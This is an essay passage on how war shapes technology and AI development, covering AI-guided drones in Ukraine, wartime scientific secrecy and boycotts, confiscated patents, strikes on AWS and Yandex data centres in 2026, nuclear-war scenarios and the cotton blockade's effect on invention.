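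These results concern unrest rather than war, but they show how a security agency's demand can help civilian AI. A program that recognises faces for the police can do much the same job at an office entrance or in a payment app. The benefit would be smaller if the government's data were useful only to the government.

### AI in the war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created enormous demand for cheap drones and for software to guide them. Both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and the pilot often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres. A drone that can recognise and follow its target can finish the attack without the link. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that such guidance raised the hit rate of attack drones from 10–20 per cent to about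 70–80 per cent. An army would then need between one and two drones per hit instead of five to ten. These are field estimates made under widely varying conditions, so they are much less reliable than results from a controlled test.

In 2025 pilots still flew most attack drones by hand, without AI guidance. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year. In July the drone-software company Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year, enough for less than 1 per cent of those drones. Other companies made similar kits, so the total share was higher. Both armies also got round jamming without AI, by flying drones that unroll a thin optical fibre and receive commands through it. Armies want the cheapest weapon that reaches its target, and better AI is only one way to get it.

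Software also helps find targets. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2024 that its Avengers system, which searches video from drones and cameras, was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Developers need large amounts of labelled video to train such systems, and the war has produced it. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected 2 million hours of drone footage since 2022. President Zelensky said in January 2026 that Ukraine had video of nearly 820,000 drone strikes on targets in 2025. The same month, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine would let its allies train AI models on battlefield data.

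There is little public evidence that any of this has improved frontier models. Most of the technology has moved from civilian to military use. Ukrainian developers often adapt small vision models that can run on a cheap computer inside a drone, and retrain them as the enemy changes its equipment and camouflage. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the V2U, a Russian drone that can search for targets by itself, used a computer module made by the American chip company Nvidia. Nvidia sells the same type of module for civilian robots.

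Battlefield video is also much less useful for a general model than its volume suggests. YouTube has said that its users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, or 2 million hours in about three days. Ukraine's footage is valuable because nobody else has so many recent pictures of Russian vehicles under fire, but few civilian companies need such pictures. The methods might spread more widely than the footage, because engineers who make a model work on a cheap chip, with a poor camera and no connection, are solving problems that also matter for civilian robots and drones.

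The war has disrupted Ukraine's own technology industry. Its exports of computer services fell from about $7.3 billion in 2022 to about $6.4 billion in 2024, and lost customers and military service could explain much of the fall. The war has probably affected frontier AI developers much less, because drone makers use few of the advanced data-centre chips used to train the largest models, and most Ukrainian engineers who now work on drones previously worked on software other than frontier AI.

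## Secrecy and broken scientific exchange

Wartime research helps other inventors only if they can find out about it. Military secrecy is one possible reason Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting productivity gain from American defence research.

Scientists need to see one another's recent work, not just textbooks. A chemist who reads a rival's results can skip a method that failed, or use one that worked and build on what it produced. Everyone in the field has had years to use older ideas, so news matters most to people working close to the latest results.

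War cuts scientists off from each other's work. Journals stop crossing the front line, organisers cancel conferences, and governments refuse visas and classify results. Scientists may also refuse to deal with colleagues on the other side, and this can go on long after the fighting stops.

### The First World War and the boycott

Before 1914, German scientists won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The First World War cut British, French and later American researchers off from German work. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures the disruption partly from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals as they arrived. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists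 held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

Allied scientists then organised a boycott of their colleagues in Germany, Austria and the other defeated countries. It shut them out of most international conferences at first, but weakened during the 1920s. It officially ended in June 1926, having lasted nearly twice as long as the war. Germany sent 174 mathematicians to the field's international congress in 1908 and none in 1920 or 1924.

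After 1914, scientists cited much less recent research from the enemy camp, but their citations of its pre-war research did not fall in the same way. Someone who left out enemy papers for patriotic reasons would presumably have left out the old ones too, so most scientists had probably not seen the new ones. (Iaria and his co-authors put the fall at about 85 per cent. This exaggerates the literal drop, because they measured it relative to citations of research from home, which rose as a share of the total. For the most important papers, the same method gives a fall of 131 per cent.)

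To find out whether the break harmed research, they measured how much each field in each country had depended on the enemy's work. They looked at the references in pre-war papers to frontier research, which they defined as the 1 per cent of papers in a field that later scientists cited most, and sorted those references by origin. Among American biochemists, 32 per cent of these references were to research from the future enemy camp, mainly Germany, compared with only 6 per cent among American biologists.

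They then followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. In simplified form, they estimated:

papersᵢₜ = β₁ × enemy relianceᵢ × afterₜ + β₂ × allied relianceᵢ × afterₜ + αᵢ + δₜ + controls + εᵢₜ

Here i is the scientist, t is the year, and "after" is 1 in the years after 1914 and 0 before. As in Gross and Sampat's equation for patents, α removes permanent differences between scientists, and δ removes changes common to everyone in a given year, including the general disruption of the war. The coefficient β₁ measures how much output changed among scientists who had relied on the enemy's frontier research, compared with those who had relied on research from home.

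Iaria and colleagues found that after 1914, American biochemists published about a third fewer papers per year, relative to American biologists. Losing access to the top 1 per cent of research did at least twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3 or 5 per cent. The more productive half of scientists lost far more output than the rest.

The effect on breakthroughs looks even larger. A breakthrough here means a Nobel Prize nominee's most-cited paper from before their last nomination. In fields like American biochemistry, a scientist's yearly chance of publishing such a paper fell by about 0.001, which was the entire pre-war rate. But only 234 of the scientists had a nomination, so a few careers could change this estimate considerably. Researchers in these fields also introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in American patents, so the damage probably reached technology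 as well.

The war disrupted science in other ways, but these do not seem to explain the results. The effect remained when Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they accounted for war deaths. They found a similar pattern within the United States, where there was no fighting. As with Gross and Sampat's patent clusters, the comparison cannot measure the total loss. It is also less clear that losing touch with enemies did more harm than losing touch with allies. The estimated effect for allied research was about half as large, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main results.

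Scientists who had relied on enemy research had still not caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

### Secret patents in the United States

In the Second World War, the American government also restricted the exchange of ideas at home. From July 1940, the patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and would then stop examining the application. Anyone who disclosed the invention risked a fine, up to two years in prison and the loss of the patent, and there was no appeal. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) puts the number of these orders at about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 applications. In radar, the orders covered 38 per cent of the applications filed from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents.

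Officials chose important inventions, so later patents cited the secret ones more often than others despite the secrecy. To account for this, Gross used differences in how long inventions had been secret when the government lifted nearly all the remaining secrecy orders on 30 November 1945. Inventions from 1940 had often been secret for years by then, compared with only a few months for those from 1945. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and filing year, including some of the roughly 13,000 that officials had considered for secrecy but let through. If secrecy discouraged later work, the older secret patents should have been cited less, relative to this comparison group, than the newer ones.

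Among inventors who had no contract with OSRD, the wartime research agency, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference came mainly from citations by inventions filed three or four years after the secret one and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed later work rather than permanently prevented it. Gross found no detectable effect for OSRD contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers.

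Secrecy also affected what companies worked on. Companies with a high share of secret patent applications were more likely to stop patenting in the same fields, and the effect was still visible in the late 1950s. Most of these companies were small or had no government research contract. Gross also searched the chemical company Du Pont's catalogues for terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 the difference between these and terms from other wartime patents had disappeared.

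The total loss may have been small. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, although there is no good comparison group to show how fast they would have grown without the orders. The orders also seem to have kept the inventions hidden, since terms from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945.

Secrecy can also slow an enemy down, as intended. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, a physicist in New York, found that pure graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish the result, which might have corrected the German physicists who reached the opposite conclusion a year later. But secrecy can also alert other countries to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

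### Colossus

The British codebreaking machine Colossus is a popular example of an invention that secrecy wasted. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office, designed it to help read messages that the German high command sent in the Lorenz cipher. The first one started work at Bletchley Park in early 1944. It had about 1,600 valves (vacuum tubes), which many engineers thought was too many to be reliable. Ten machines were running by the end of the war. The codebreakers then dismantled most of them, Flowers burned his drawings on orders, and the public learned almost nothing about Colossus until the 1970s.

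The dates don't support the conclusion that secrecy about Colossus held back computing by 30 years. In February 1946 the Americans publicly demonstrated ENIAC, an electronic computer with about 18,000 valves, which showed that large electronic machines could work. The secrecy had hidden this for about two years, mostly during the war.

The next big step was to store a computer's program in its memory, which Colossus could not do. Its operators set it up with switches and plugs for a narrow range of codebreaking tasks. A description of the stored-program design circulated in the United States from 1945, and Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge learned more about it at a summer course in Philadelphia in 1946. His machine ran in 1949 and became the model for J. Lyons's business computer. Manchester had run a stored program in 1948. That project owed something to Max Newman, who had led the section that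 used Colossus and knew what electronics could do, though he could not talk about the machine.

Secrecy harmed Flowers. According to a widely repeated story, the Bank of England refused to lend him money to build a similar machine because it did not believe one could work, and he could not reply that he had already built several. Secrecy may also have kept British industry from making full use of his team's experience. But it probably delayed computing as a whole very little.

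### The confiscated German patents

War can also remove barriers to using other people's inventions. The United States confiscated more than 4,500 German and other enemy-owned chemical patents during the First World War. From 1919 to 1926, a foundation licensed 727 of them to American companies at low rates, whether or not the original owners agreed.

Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, divided nearly 130,000 American chemical patents into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which had received at least one licence. They compared how patenting by American inventors changed in the licensed fields and in the others, and found that licensing was associated with 20 to 25 per cent more American patents. Companies may have wanted licences in fields that were about to grow anyway, but the estimated effect was slightly larger when Moser and Voena used the number of patents available for licensing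 to allow for this.

The full benefits took eight or nine years to appear. German companies had left important details out of their patents. BASF did this with its ammonia process, which American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce. In a 1923 court case, a trained American chemist could not make a gout drug from the confiscated patents. Companies had to learn by making the products themselves. Du Pont's own licences had roughly four times as much effect on its inventions as licences held by other firms.

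These patents were already public before the war, so licensing mainly gave American companies the right to use them. A better example of cheaper access to knowledge comes from the Second World War, when the American government let publishers reprint German science books without the copyright owners' consent. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2021) found that the lower cost helped scientists at poorer institutions use the books in new research. According to an American Economic Association summary, English-language citations of the reprinted books rose by 67 per cent relative to the comparison groups.

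Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that American licensing of confiscated German patents was associated with 28 per cent more invention in Germany in the affected fields, even though confiscation could have discouraged inventors there. So a war can make knowledge easier to use even as it stops new knowledge from crossing borders. But a government could have bought licences or cut the price of books without a war.

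### How open AI research was in 2025 and 2026

AI research was much more open in 2017, when Google published the transformer, than it is now. In 2023 OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and details of its training method out of its report on the model, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some of its more important papers by six months.

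Chinese companies were more open about their methods. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, with a paper on how DeepSeek had trained it. R1 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download the numbers that determine how it behaves. Others can run and adapt such a model, though they usually can't see its training data. Most of the strongest open-weight models in 2026 still came from China, but they trailed the best closed American ones.

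American and Chinese researchers built on each other's work. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 from open-weight models by Meta and Alibaba, and researchers at Stanford and elsewhere used an Alibaba model to develop s1, a cheap reasoning model.

Researchers also moved from China to the United States. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who wrote leading papers for a major AI conference in 2022. Of those who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at one. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

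### What wartime classification would stop

The American patent office can still order inventions kept secret, but from 2005 to 2015 it did so for only about one in every 5,000 applications. Patents also matter less in AI than they did in radar, because companies can keep their training methods as trade secrets. A wartime government would have to restrict papers, model releases and hiring more directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule a few months later, but a government at war could bring back a similar rule without the exemption.

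Such restrictions could stop new open-weight releases, joint papers and international conferences, and could bar many foreign researchers from leading laboratories. They could not recall models people had already downloaded. Universities and small companies would probably lose the most, since they depend on other people's models and can't afford to train their own. Gross similarly found that secrecy orders did the most harm to small firms without government research contracts.

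The largest AI companies might lose much less from secrecy. They already keep their best methods secret, so several of them probably solve the same problems separately. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining the training method, and DeepSeek came close to matching the model four months later. If a rival can rediscover a secret method that quickly, classifying it may not add much delay.

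How much secrecy slows progress depends on whether companies find different methods and how many of those methods leak. Suppose four companies each find one method a year that cuts the compute they need by 20 per cent. If all four find the same method, each needs 80 per cent as much compute as before, and secrecy makes no difference. If they find different methods and share them all, each needs only 41 per cent (0.8⁴). If they publish nothing, but each learns one rival's method through gossip and new employees, each needs 64 per cent. Strict classification that stopped these leaks would raise that to 80 per cent, so each company would need a quarter more compute for the same result.

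The loss from secrecy depends on how AI companies keep up with one another. Classification would slow them very little if they mostly make the same discoveries independently, but it could slow them a good deal if they learn from their rivals' former employees, even though they publish almost nothing. There is no good public measure of how much each route contributes.

Companies also learn from their competitors' products. In 2024, OpenAI revealed that training with trial and error could make a model reason better and that longer reasoning produced better answers, though it did not publish its method. Other developers then knew that the approach was worth trying. A government that classified the models as well as the methods would hide such findings too.

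The US government could limit the damage from secrecy at home by letting companies share secret work with one another, as it did with some OSRD contractors. The leading developers might then see more of their rivals' methods than they do in peacetime, and progress among these companies could even speed up. Foreign researchers would be harder to replace, because much of what they know is practical experience that never appears in a paper, like the details missing from the German chemical patents. If the United States excluded Chinese researchers during a war, many might build careers elsewhere and not return when it ended.

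## Destroyed laboratories, lost scientists and bombed data centres

Unlike secrecy and boycotts, fighting can kill scientists and destroy their laboratories. It also cuts off electricity and drives skilled people abroad. Most of this damage happens in the countries where the fighting takes place. The United States has largely escaped it, which is one reason American history makes war look so good for technology.

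### War sites and countries that fight elsewhere

In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) matched economic data for 60 countries from 1870 to 2023 with the wars of the period. For wars between states, they located 1,737 battles within present-day borders to identify which countries were war sites. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, for example, they counted Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Israel as war sites and the United States as a country that fought elsewhere. They measured a war's intensity by its casualties (dead, wounded, missing and captured) as a share of the war site's population.

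They then followed each economy for eight years after a war began. In simplified form, they estimated:

yᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ − yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ = φₕ × intensityₜ + controls + error

Here y is output, capital or TFP in country i, t is the year the war starts and h is the number of years since then. The coefficient φ measures how far the country has moved from its earlier trend, and can differ between war sites, countries fighting elsewhere and countries that stay out. The results below are for a war with casualties equal to 2 per cent of the population, which is about average.

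| | Output | Capital stock | TFP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War sites | Nearly 10% lower after about four years, still about 5% lower after eight | More than 4% lower within eight years | Falls immediately and sharply |
| Countries fighting elsewhere | No clear change | Small fall | Slight rise, not statistically significant |
| Third countries | Small fall on average, about 2% in close trading partners | Small fall | No clear change |

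War sites took about 12 years to return to their earlier trend, although half of the wars lasted two years or less. Lost buildings and machines explain only a small part of the fall in output. If capital's share of national income is 0.3, a 4 per cent fall in capital lowers output by about 1.2 per cent. The rest must come from fewer workers or lower total factor productivity, which can fall when factories lose electricity or suppliers.

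Military spending rose by about 2.5 per cent of GDP both in war sites and in countries fighting elsewhere. If military demand were enough to raise productivity, war sites should have gained something too, but even those on the winning side lost output.

Federle and colleagues never count the United States as a war site, because they leave out naval battles and fighting on remote islands, including the attack on Pearl Harbor. For both world wars, the country is therefore in the group whose total factor productivity rose slightly. But that rise is too uncertain to show that fighting abroad makes a country more productive, and Field found that American manufacturing productivity fell during the Second World War. It's safer to conclude that the United States avoided the collapse that war sites suffered.

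A weak economy can also cause a war, which would make war look more harmful than it is. This seems to be a problem when studying civil wars, since growth often slowed before those wars began. Federle and his co-authors found no such slowdown before wars between states. They also read the history of each of these wars, dropped six that had short-term economic motives (such as Argentina's invasion of the Falklands) and got very similar results.

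### Scientists and buildings in German universities

Figures for a whole economy give little information about research. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how losing scientists and losing buildings affected the scientific output of departments in German-speaking universities. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and Allied bombers later destroyed many university buildings. The comparison is possible because some departments lost many scientists and others lost much of their space, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their research.

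Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output typically varied), and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. Dismissing the very best scientists did much more damage than the average dismissal, because they had attracted other good researchers.

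The dismissals began in peacetime, so this is evidence about losing scientists, not about war itself. Waldinger's first observations after the bombing come from 1950, after universities had had five years to repair and improvise. A chemist whose laboratory burned down in 1944 presumably got very little done that year, but the study would miss most of that loss.

### Researchers lost since 2022

*War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) examines the loss of scientists and research facilities after Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukraine's top 100 universities published 8,709 papers in 2021 and 7,857 in 2022, a fall of about 10 per cent. The war had damaged 22 of these universities and forced five to move. Joint work between Ukrainian and Russian scientists fell by more than 40 per cent. Ganguli and Waldinger attribute most of the fall in papers to the loss of people and of international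 cooperation, and only a little to damaged buildings.

Their estimates of how many scientists left vary widely:

- Ukraine's science ministry thought that about 6,000 of the country's 60,000 researchers, or 10 per cent, had gone abroad.
- A survey in early 2023 put the share at 18.9 per cent, but the people who answered may not have been typical.
- Among 535 leading scientists, 5.4 per cent had published with a foreign address. This probably misses many who had moved, since papers take time to appear and some emigrants kept using their Ukrainian address.

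Ukraine barred most men between 18 and 60 from leaving, and some researchers joined the army, so emigration figures also understate how many stopped doing research. The fall in papers probably understates the disruption too, because much of the work published in 2022 was finished before the invasion. Ganguli and Waldinger worry most about researchers who never return. In Germany and Austria, the universities that lost the most Jewish scientists had still not recovered half a century later.

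Russia lost skilled people even though nearly all the fighting in 2022 was in Ukraine. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (2023), Johannes Wachs tracked active programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Of those who had been in Russia in early 2021, 11.1 per cent listed another country by November 2022, compared with 2.8 per cent of those in similar countries nearby. A further 13.2 per cent had hidden their location. The programmers who left had been more active than those who stayed and had worked with more people.

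Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the staff of Russian IT companies, were abroad, and that 80 per cent of them still worked for Russian firms. If he was right, Russia kept most of their work, at least at first. But a country can lose researchers to emigration even when the fighting is elsewhere and its laboratories are undamaged.

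### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Until 2026, economists could study the bombing of universities and factories but had almost no evidence about data centres. That changed in early March, when Iran retaliated for American and Israeli attacks. Drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage.

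AWS at first expected to need at least a day to restore power and connectivity, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Several banks in the UAE also had outages, though it was unclear whether the strikes had caused them. In April a second group of AWS facilities in Bahrain went down, taking the company's whole Bahrain region offline.

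More than six months after the first strikes, AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the UAE, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved, using backups or copies they could still reach. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones in September and gave no date for full recovery. It promised customers in Bahrain another update in early 2027.

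The three zones were meant to prevent such a loss. Cloud companies put each zone in separate buildings with separate power, so that an accident in one doesn't affect the others. If each zone had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a long failure in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing in the same year would be one in a billion. But an enemy who can reach one zone can usually reach the others, so in wartime the failures aren't independent, and a copy in another country protects data much better than a copy across town.

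The strikes also affected plans for a much larger project, Stargate UAE, which is part of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus's capacity but had not signed a lease more than a year after the May 2025 announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Officials in the UAE were considering underground data centres and anti-drone defences, which would add to the cost.

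Connor Martin wrote in October, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, that the Stargate project was reportedly under review. Iran had threatened the campus by name, and insurance in the region had become more expensive. It is hard to know how much of the delay the war caused, because projects of this size often run late. Still, a company that can build elsewhere has good reason to, and the same chips could go to another country. So far, the war may have affected where companies build AI data centres more than how many they build.

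### Ukrainian and Russian data centres

Russia began systematically attacking data centres in Kyiv in September 2026. About 100,000 households in and around the city had internet problems after strikes on 23 September, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*. The hosting company MiroHost lost the Ukrainian data centre that housed its equipment, but 90 to 95 per cent of its customers used servers abroad and noticed no disruption.

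The attacks continued in October. Parkovyi, a data centre in central Kyiv, closed for good on 1 October and moved its customers' data to the European Union. Mediasat's *Russia damages another Kyiv data center, GigaCenter* (2026) reports that Omega Telecom shut its Kyiv site five days later. On 19 October ballistic missiles destroyed a Datagroup site, and GigaCenter was damaged the next day. These sites mostly handled internet traffic, websites and business data, so we can learn more from the attacks about keeping a country online than about training AI models.

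Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine as well as taxis, payments, cloud services and an AI assistant. Drones struck Yandex data centres in Sasovo on 8 October, near Kaluga on 9 October and in Vladimir on 11 October. They also hit a site owned by the social media company VK and one that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

Yandex lost three of its six data centres to Ukrainian strikes in four days, but had practised for the loss of only one. Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) describes failures in payments, taxi rides and online orders, as well as postponed court hearings. Russian law had made the damage worse by requiring companies to store data in Russia, whereas Ukraine had kept important data in allied countries. In the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers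 could backfire on Moscow* (2026), Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business, says about 80 per cent of Russia's data centres are in or around Moscow.

Yandex restored the main functions of its services fairly quickly. By 30 October all the services were available again, though some features were still missing, according to *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026). The company eventually recovered 97.16 per cent of the affected customer data. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) reports that the remaining 2.84 per cent had no backup, and that customers who had switched on Yandex's backup tools lost nothing.

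New equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to an industry source quoted in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Yandex has since opened another zone and says it will spread its computers across more locations. Other Russian operators are buying protection against drones, and some Russian firms have reportedly started to move their computing abroad.

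Two of the sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which it used mainly to train AI models. The Russian science outlet T-invariant claimed that all three had stopped working. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), which summarises T-invariant's investigation, the data centres cooled their servers with outside air, which carried soot into the equipment and caused short circuits. Cleaning could take half a year, and replacing ruined chips could take years because of sanctions. These claims are uncertain because Yandex did not disclose the condition of the machines.

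Even losing all three supercomputers would have been a small loss by the standards of frontier AI. They contained roughly 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips, a type introduced in 2020, while the American company xAI was already running about 100,000 newer chips at a single site in 2024. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, thinks the strikes have set Russia far behind in AI. His view is compatible with that of Martin, who expects a further setback for Russia but almost no effect on the global race, because Russia was already three to five years behind by the estimate of a Russian university close to the Kremlin.

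### Whether people still matter more than equipment

Waldinger's result may not mean that a country should worry more about its AI researchers than its data centres, because AI chips can be harder to replace than university buildings. German universities could rebuild after the war with ordinary bricks, labour and laboratory equipment. A company that loses its AI chips has to buy more from a handful of suppliers, often after a long wait, and a country under sanctions may not be able to buy them at all.

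The damage therefore depends heavily on whether new chips keep arriving. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, expects another 100,000 in steady deliveries over the next year, and loses 30,000 in an attack. If the deliveries continue, it is back to 100,000 in less than four months and ends the year with 170,000 instead of 200,000. If they stop, it ends the year with 70,000. The first case is much like that of a bombed German department, while Yandex may be closer to the second.

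(The example assumes that the company has somewhere to put the new chips. If the attack also destroyed the building and its power connection, the company might have to wait for those instead.)

A trained model is easier to protect because it consists of files, which a developer can copy to another continent in a few hours. The model can then survive the destruction of a data centre. The attacks on AWS and Yandex showed that even large cloud companies can lose data if there is no copy elsewhere, but this can be fixed cheaply before a war. Keeping the model available to millions of users is much harder, because that also takes a lot of chips.

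AI researchers also depend on equipment more than most of the scientists Waldinger studied. A mathematician who lost an office in 1944 could keep working at a kitchen table, but an AI researcher usually needs chips to test an idea for a better training method, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If chips run short, researchers become less productive even if none of them leaves.

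Losing people may still do more lasting harm. A new employee needs years to gain the practical experience of the researcher who left, while a replacement chip works once installed. Emigrants also tend to attract former colleagues, so one departure can lead to others. Russia's case doesn't help settle which loss does more lasting harm, because the country lost engineers and access to advanced chips at the same time.

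Waldinger's long-run result probably applies to AI as long as the world's chip factories keep working, but his short-run result probably doesn't. A developer that loses most of its chips for a year could fall far behind its competitors even if it can replace them later, and in a race or a war, that year might matter more than the recovery.

None of the 2026 strikes showed whether this holds for a leading AI company. The largest American developers train most of their models in the United States, far from Iran, Russia and Ukraine. As long as American territory stays safe, their position is like that of the countries in Federle's study that fight wars elsewhere, and a war is more likely to harm them by disrupting their supplies. The Iran war has already disrupted supplies of energy and helium, and a war over Taiwan could destroy the factories that make most advanced chips.

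### A nuclear exchange

Nuclear war could damage American data centres and power stations and kill researchers, all at once. The most useful official study is still *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. In one of its scenarios, a limited Soviet attack on oil refineries, with ten missiles carrying 80 warheads, destroys about 64 per cent of American refining capacity and kills around 5 million people.

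The study's scenario shows how vulnerable a concentrated industry can be. The study does not cover AI chips, but advanced chip making is much more concentrated than American oil refining was in 1979. Most of the leading factories are in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on the chips. A few warheads could therefore stop advanced chip production almost everywhere, even if most of the world's factories and cities survived.

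A large attack would be far worse. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed government estimates that put immediate deaths at 35 to 77 per cent of the US population. The survivors would have to restart basic production before their stocks of food, fuel and spare parts ran out. Advanced chips would come late in the recovery, because a chip factory needs very pure chemicals, specialised machines from several countries and electricity that almost never fails.

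Experts disagree about how much of the power grid would survive. A nuclear explosion high above a country sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electrical equipment over a huge area. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, concluded in 2019 that one such explosion could black out several states, but probably not the whole country for months. A commission set up by Congress was much more pessimistic in 2008. The institute's estimate leaves out direct hits on cities, power stations and the people who run them.

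Famine could kill more people than the explosions. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people, because soot from burning cities could block sunlight. The death toll depends on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, which researchers dispute. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found a much weaker effect on the climate than earlier studies had.

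Some data centres would probably survive even a large war, since many are far from cities and military bases. Their owners could keep running existing models if they had power, staff and spare parts, but they couldn't replace chips that wore out if no new ones were being made. If 5 per cent of the remaining chips failed each year, about 60 per cent would still work after ten years (0.95¹⁰). A full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia seems more likely to delay frontier AI by decades than by years, but this is only a guess, because none of these studies estimates how long it would take to rebuild the chip industry.

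## Blockades and shortages of materials

A war can stop an undamaged factory by cutting off something it needs. Sometimes engineers find a substitute, and the shortage speeds up a technology. Otherwise work slows or stops until the supply returns. The result depends mostly on whether the science behind a substitute already exists, how many steps are needed to make it in quantity, and how long stocks last.

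How long stocks last is simple to estimate:

years of cover = stock / (yearly need − yearly supply that still arrives)

A country that holds 600 tons of a material, needs 800 a year and still receives 200 a year can meet its needs for one year. If a substitute takes two years to become available, the country has 500 tons a year to use in the meantime, so it must cut consumption by more than a third.

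### Indian cotton in British mills

In 1860 British cotton mills bought 77 per cent of their raw cotton from the United States and 17 per cent from India. When the American Civil War began, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports, and British textile output fell by as much as half. Mills had to use more Indian cotton, which was dirtier, had shorter fibres and was harder to separate from its seeds.

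The economist Walker Hanlon used British patents to see how inventors responded. In a working paper, Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, he picked out three kinds of machine that mattered most for Indian cotton: gins (which remove seeds), openers and scutchers (which loosen and clean the fibres), and carding machines that remove dirt. He compared them with 19 other kinds of machine for preparing and spinning cotton, by estimating:

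log(patents)ⱼₜ = α + β × (warₜ × Indianⱼ) + Ψⱼ + ξₜ + eⱼₜ

Here j is the kind of machine and t is the period. "War" is 1 from 1861 to 1865, and "Indian" is 1 for the three kinds that helped with Indian cotton. As in Gross and Sampat's equation, Ψ and ξ remove permanent differences between kinds and changes common to all kinds. Hanlon's estimate of β is 1.127, so patents for the three kinds roughly tripled relative to the others (e^1.127 ≈ 3.1). With so few kinds of machine, the result could be partly due to chance, but it narrowly passes his most conservative test.

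Inventors could respond quickly because many of the changes were small. Dobson & Barlow, a leading machine maker, received wartime orders to alter at least 1,085 existing carding machines. It had made no gins just before the war, but then went through four designs in four years. Hanlon estimates that mills at first wasted about 22 per cent of the Indian cotton they bought, but only 15.5 to 17.9 per cent by 1866–68.

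Prices also suggest that the new machines worked. Indian cotton became cheaper relative to American cotton at the start of the war, as one would expect when its supply suddenly rises. But from late 1862 its relative price recovered to the pre-war level, even though it was still far more plentiful than before. The relative prices of Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, for which few people designed machines, did not recover in this way. Both findings remain in the published article, Hanlon (2015).

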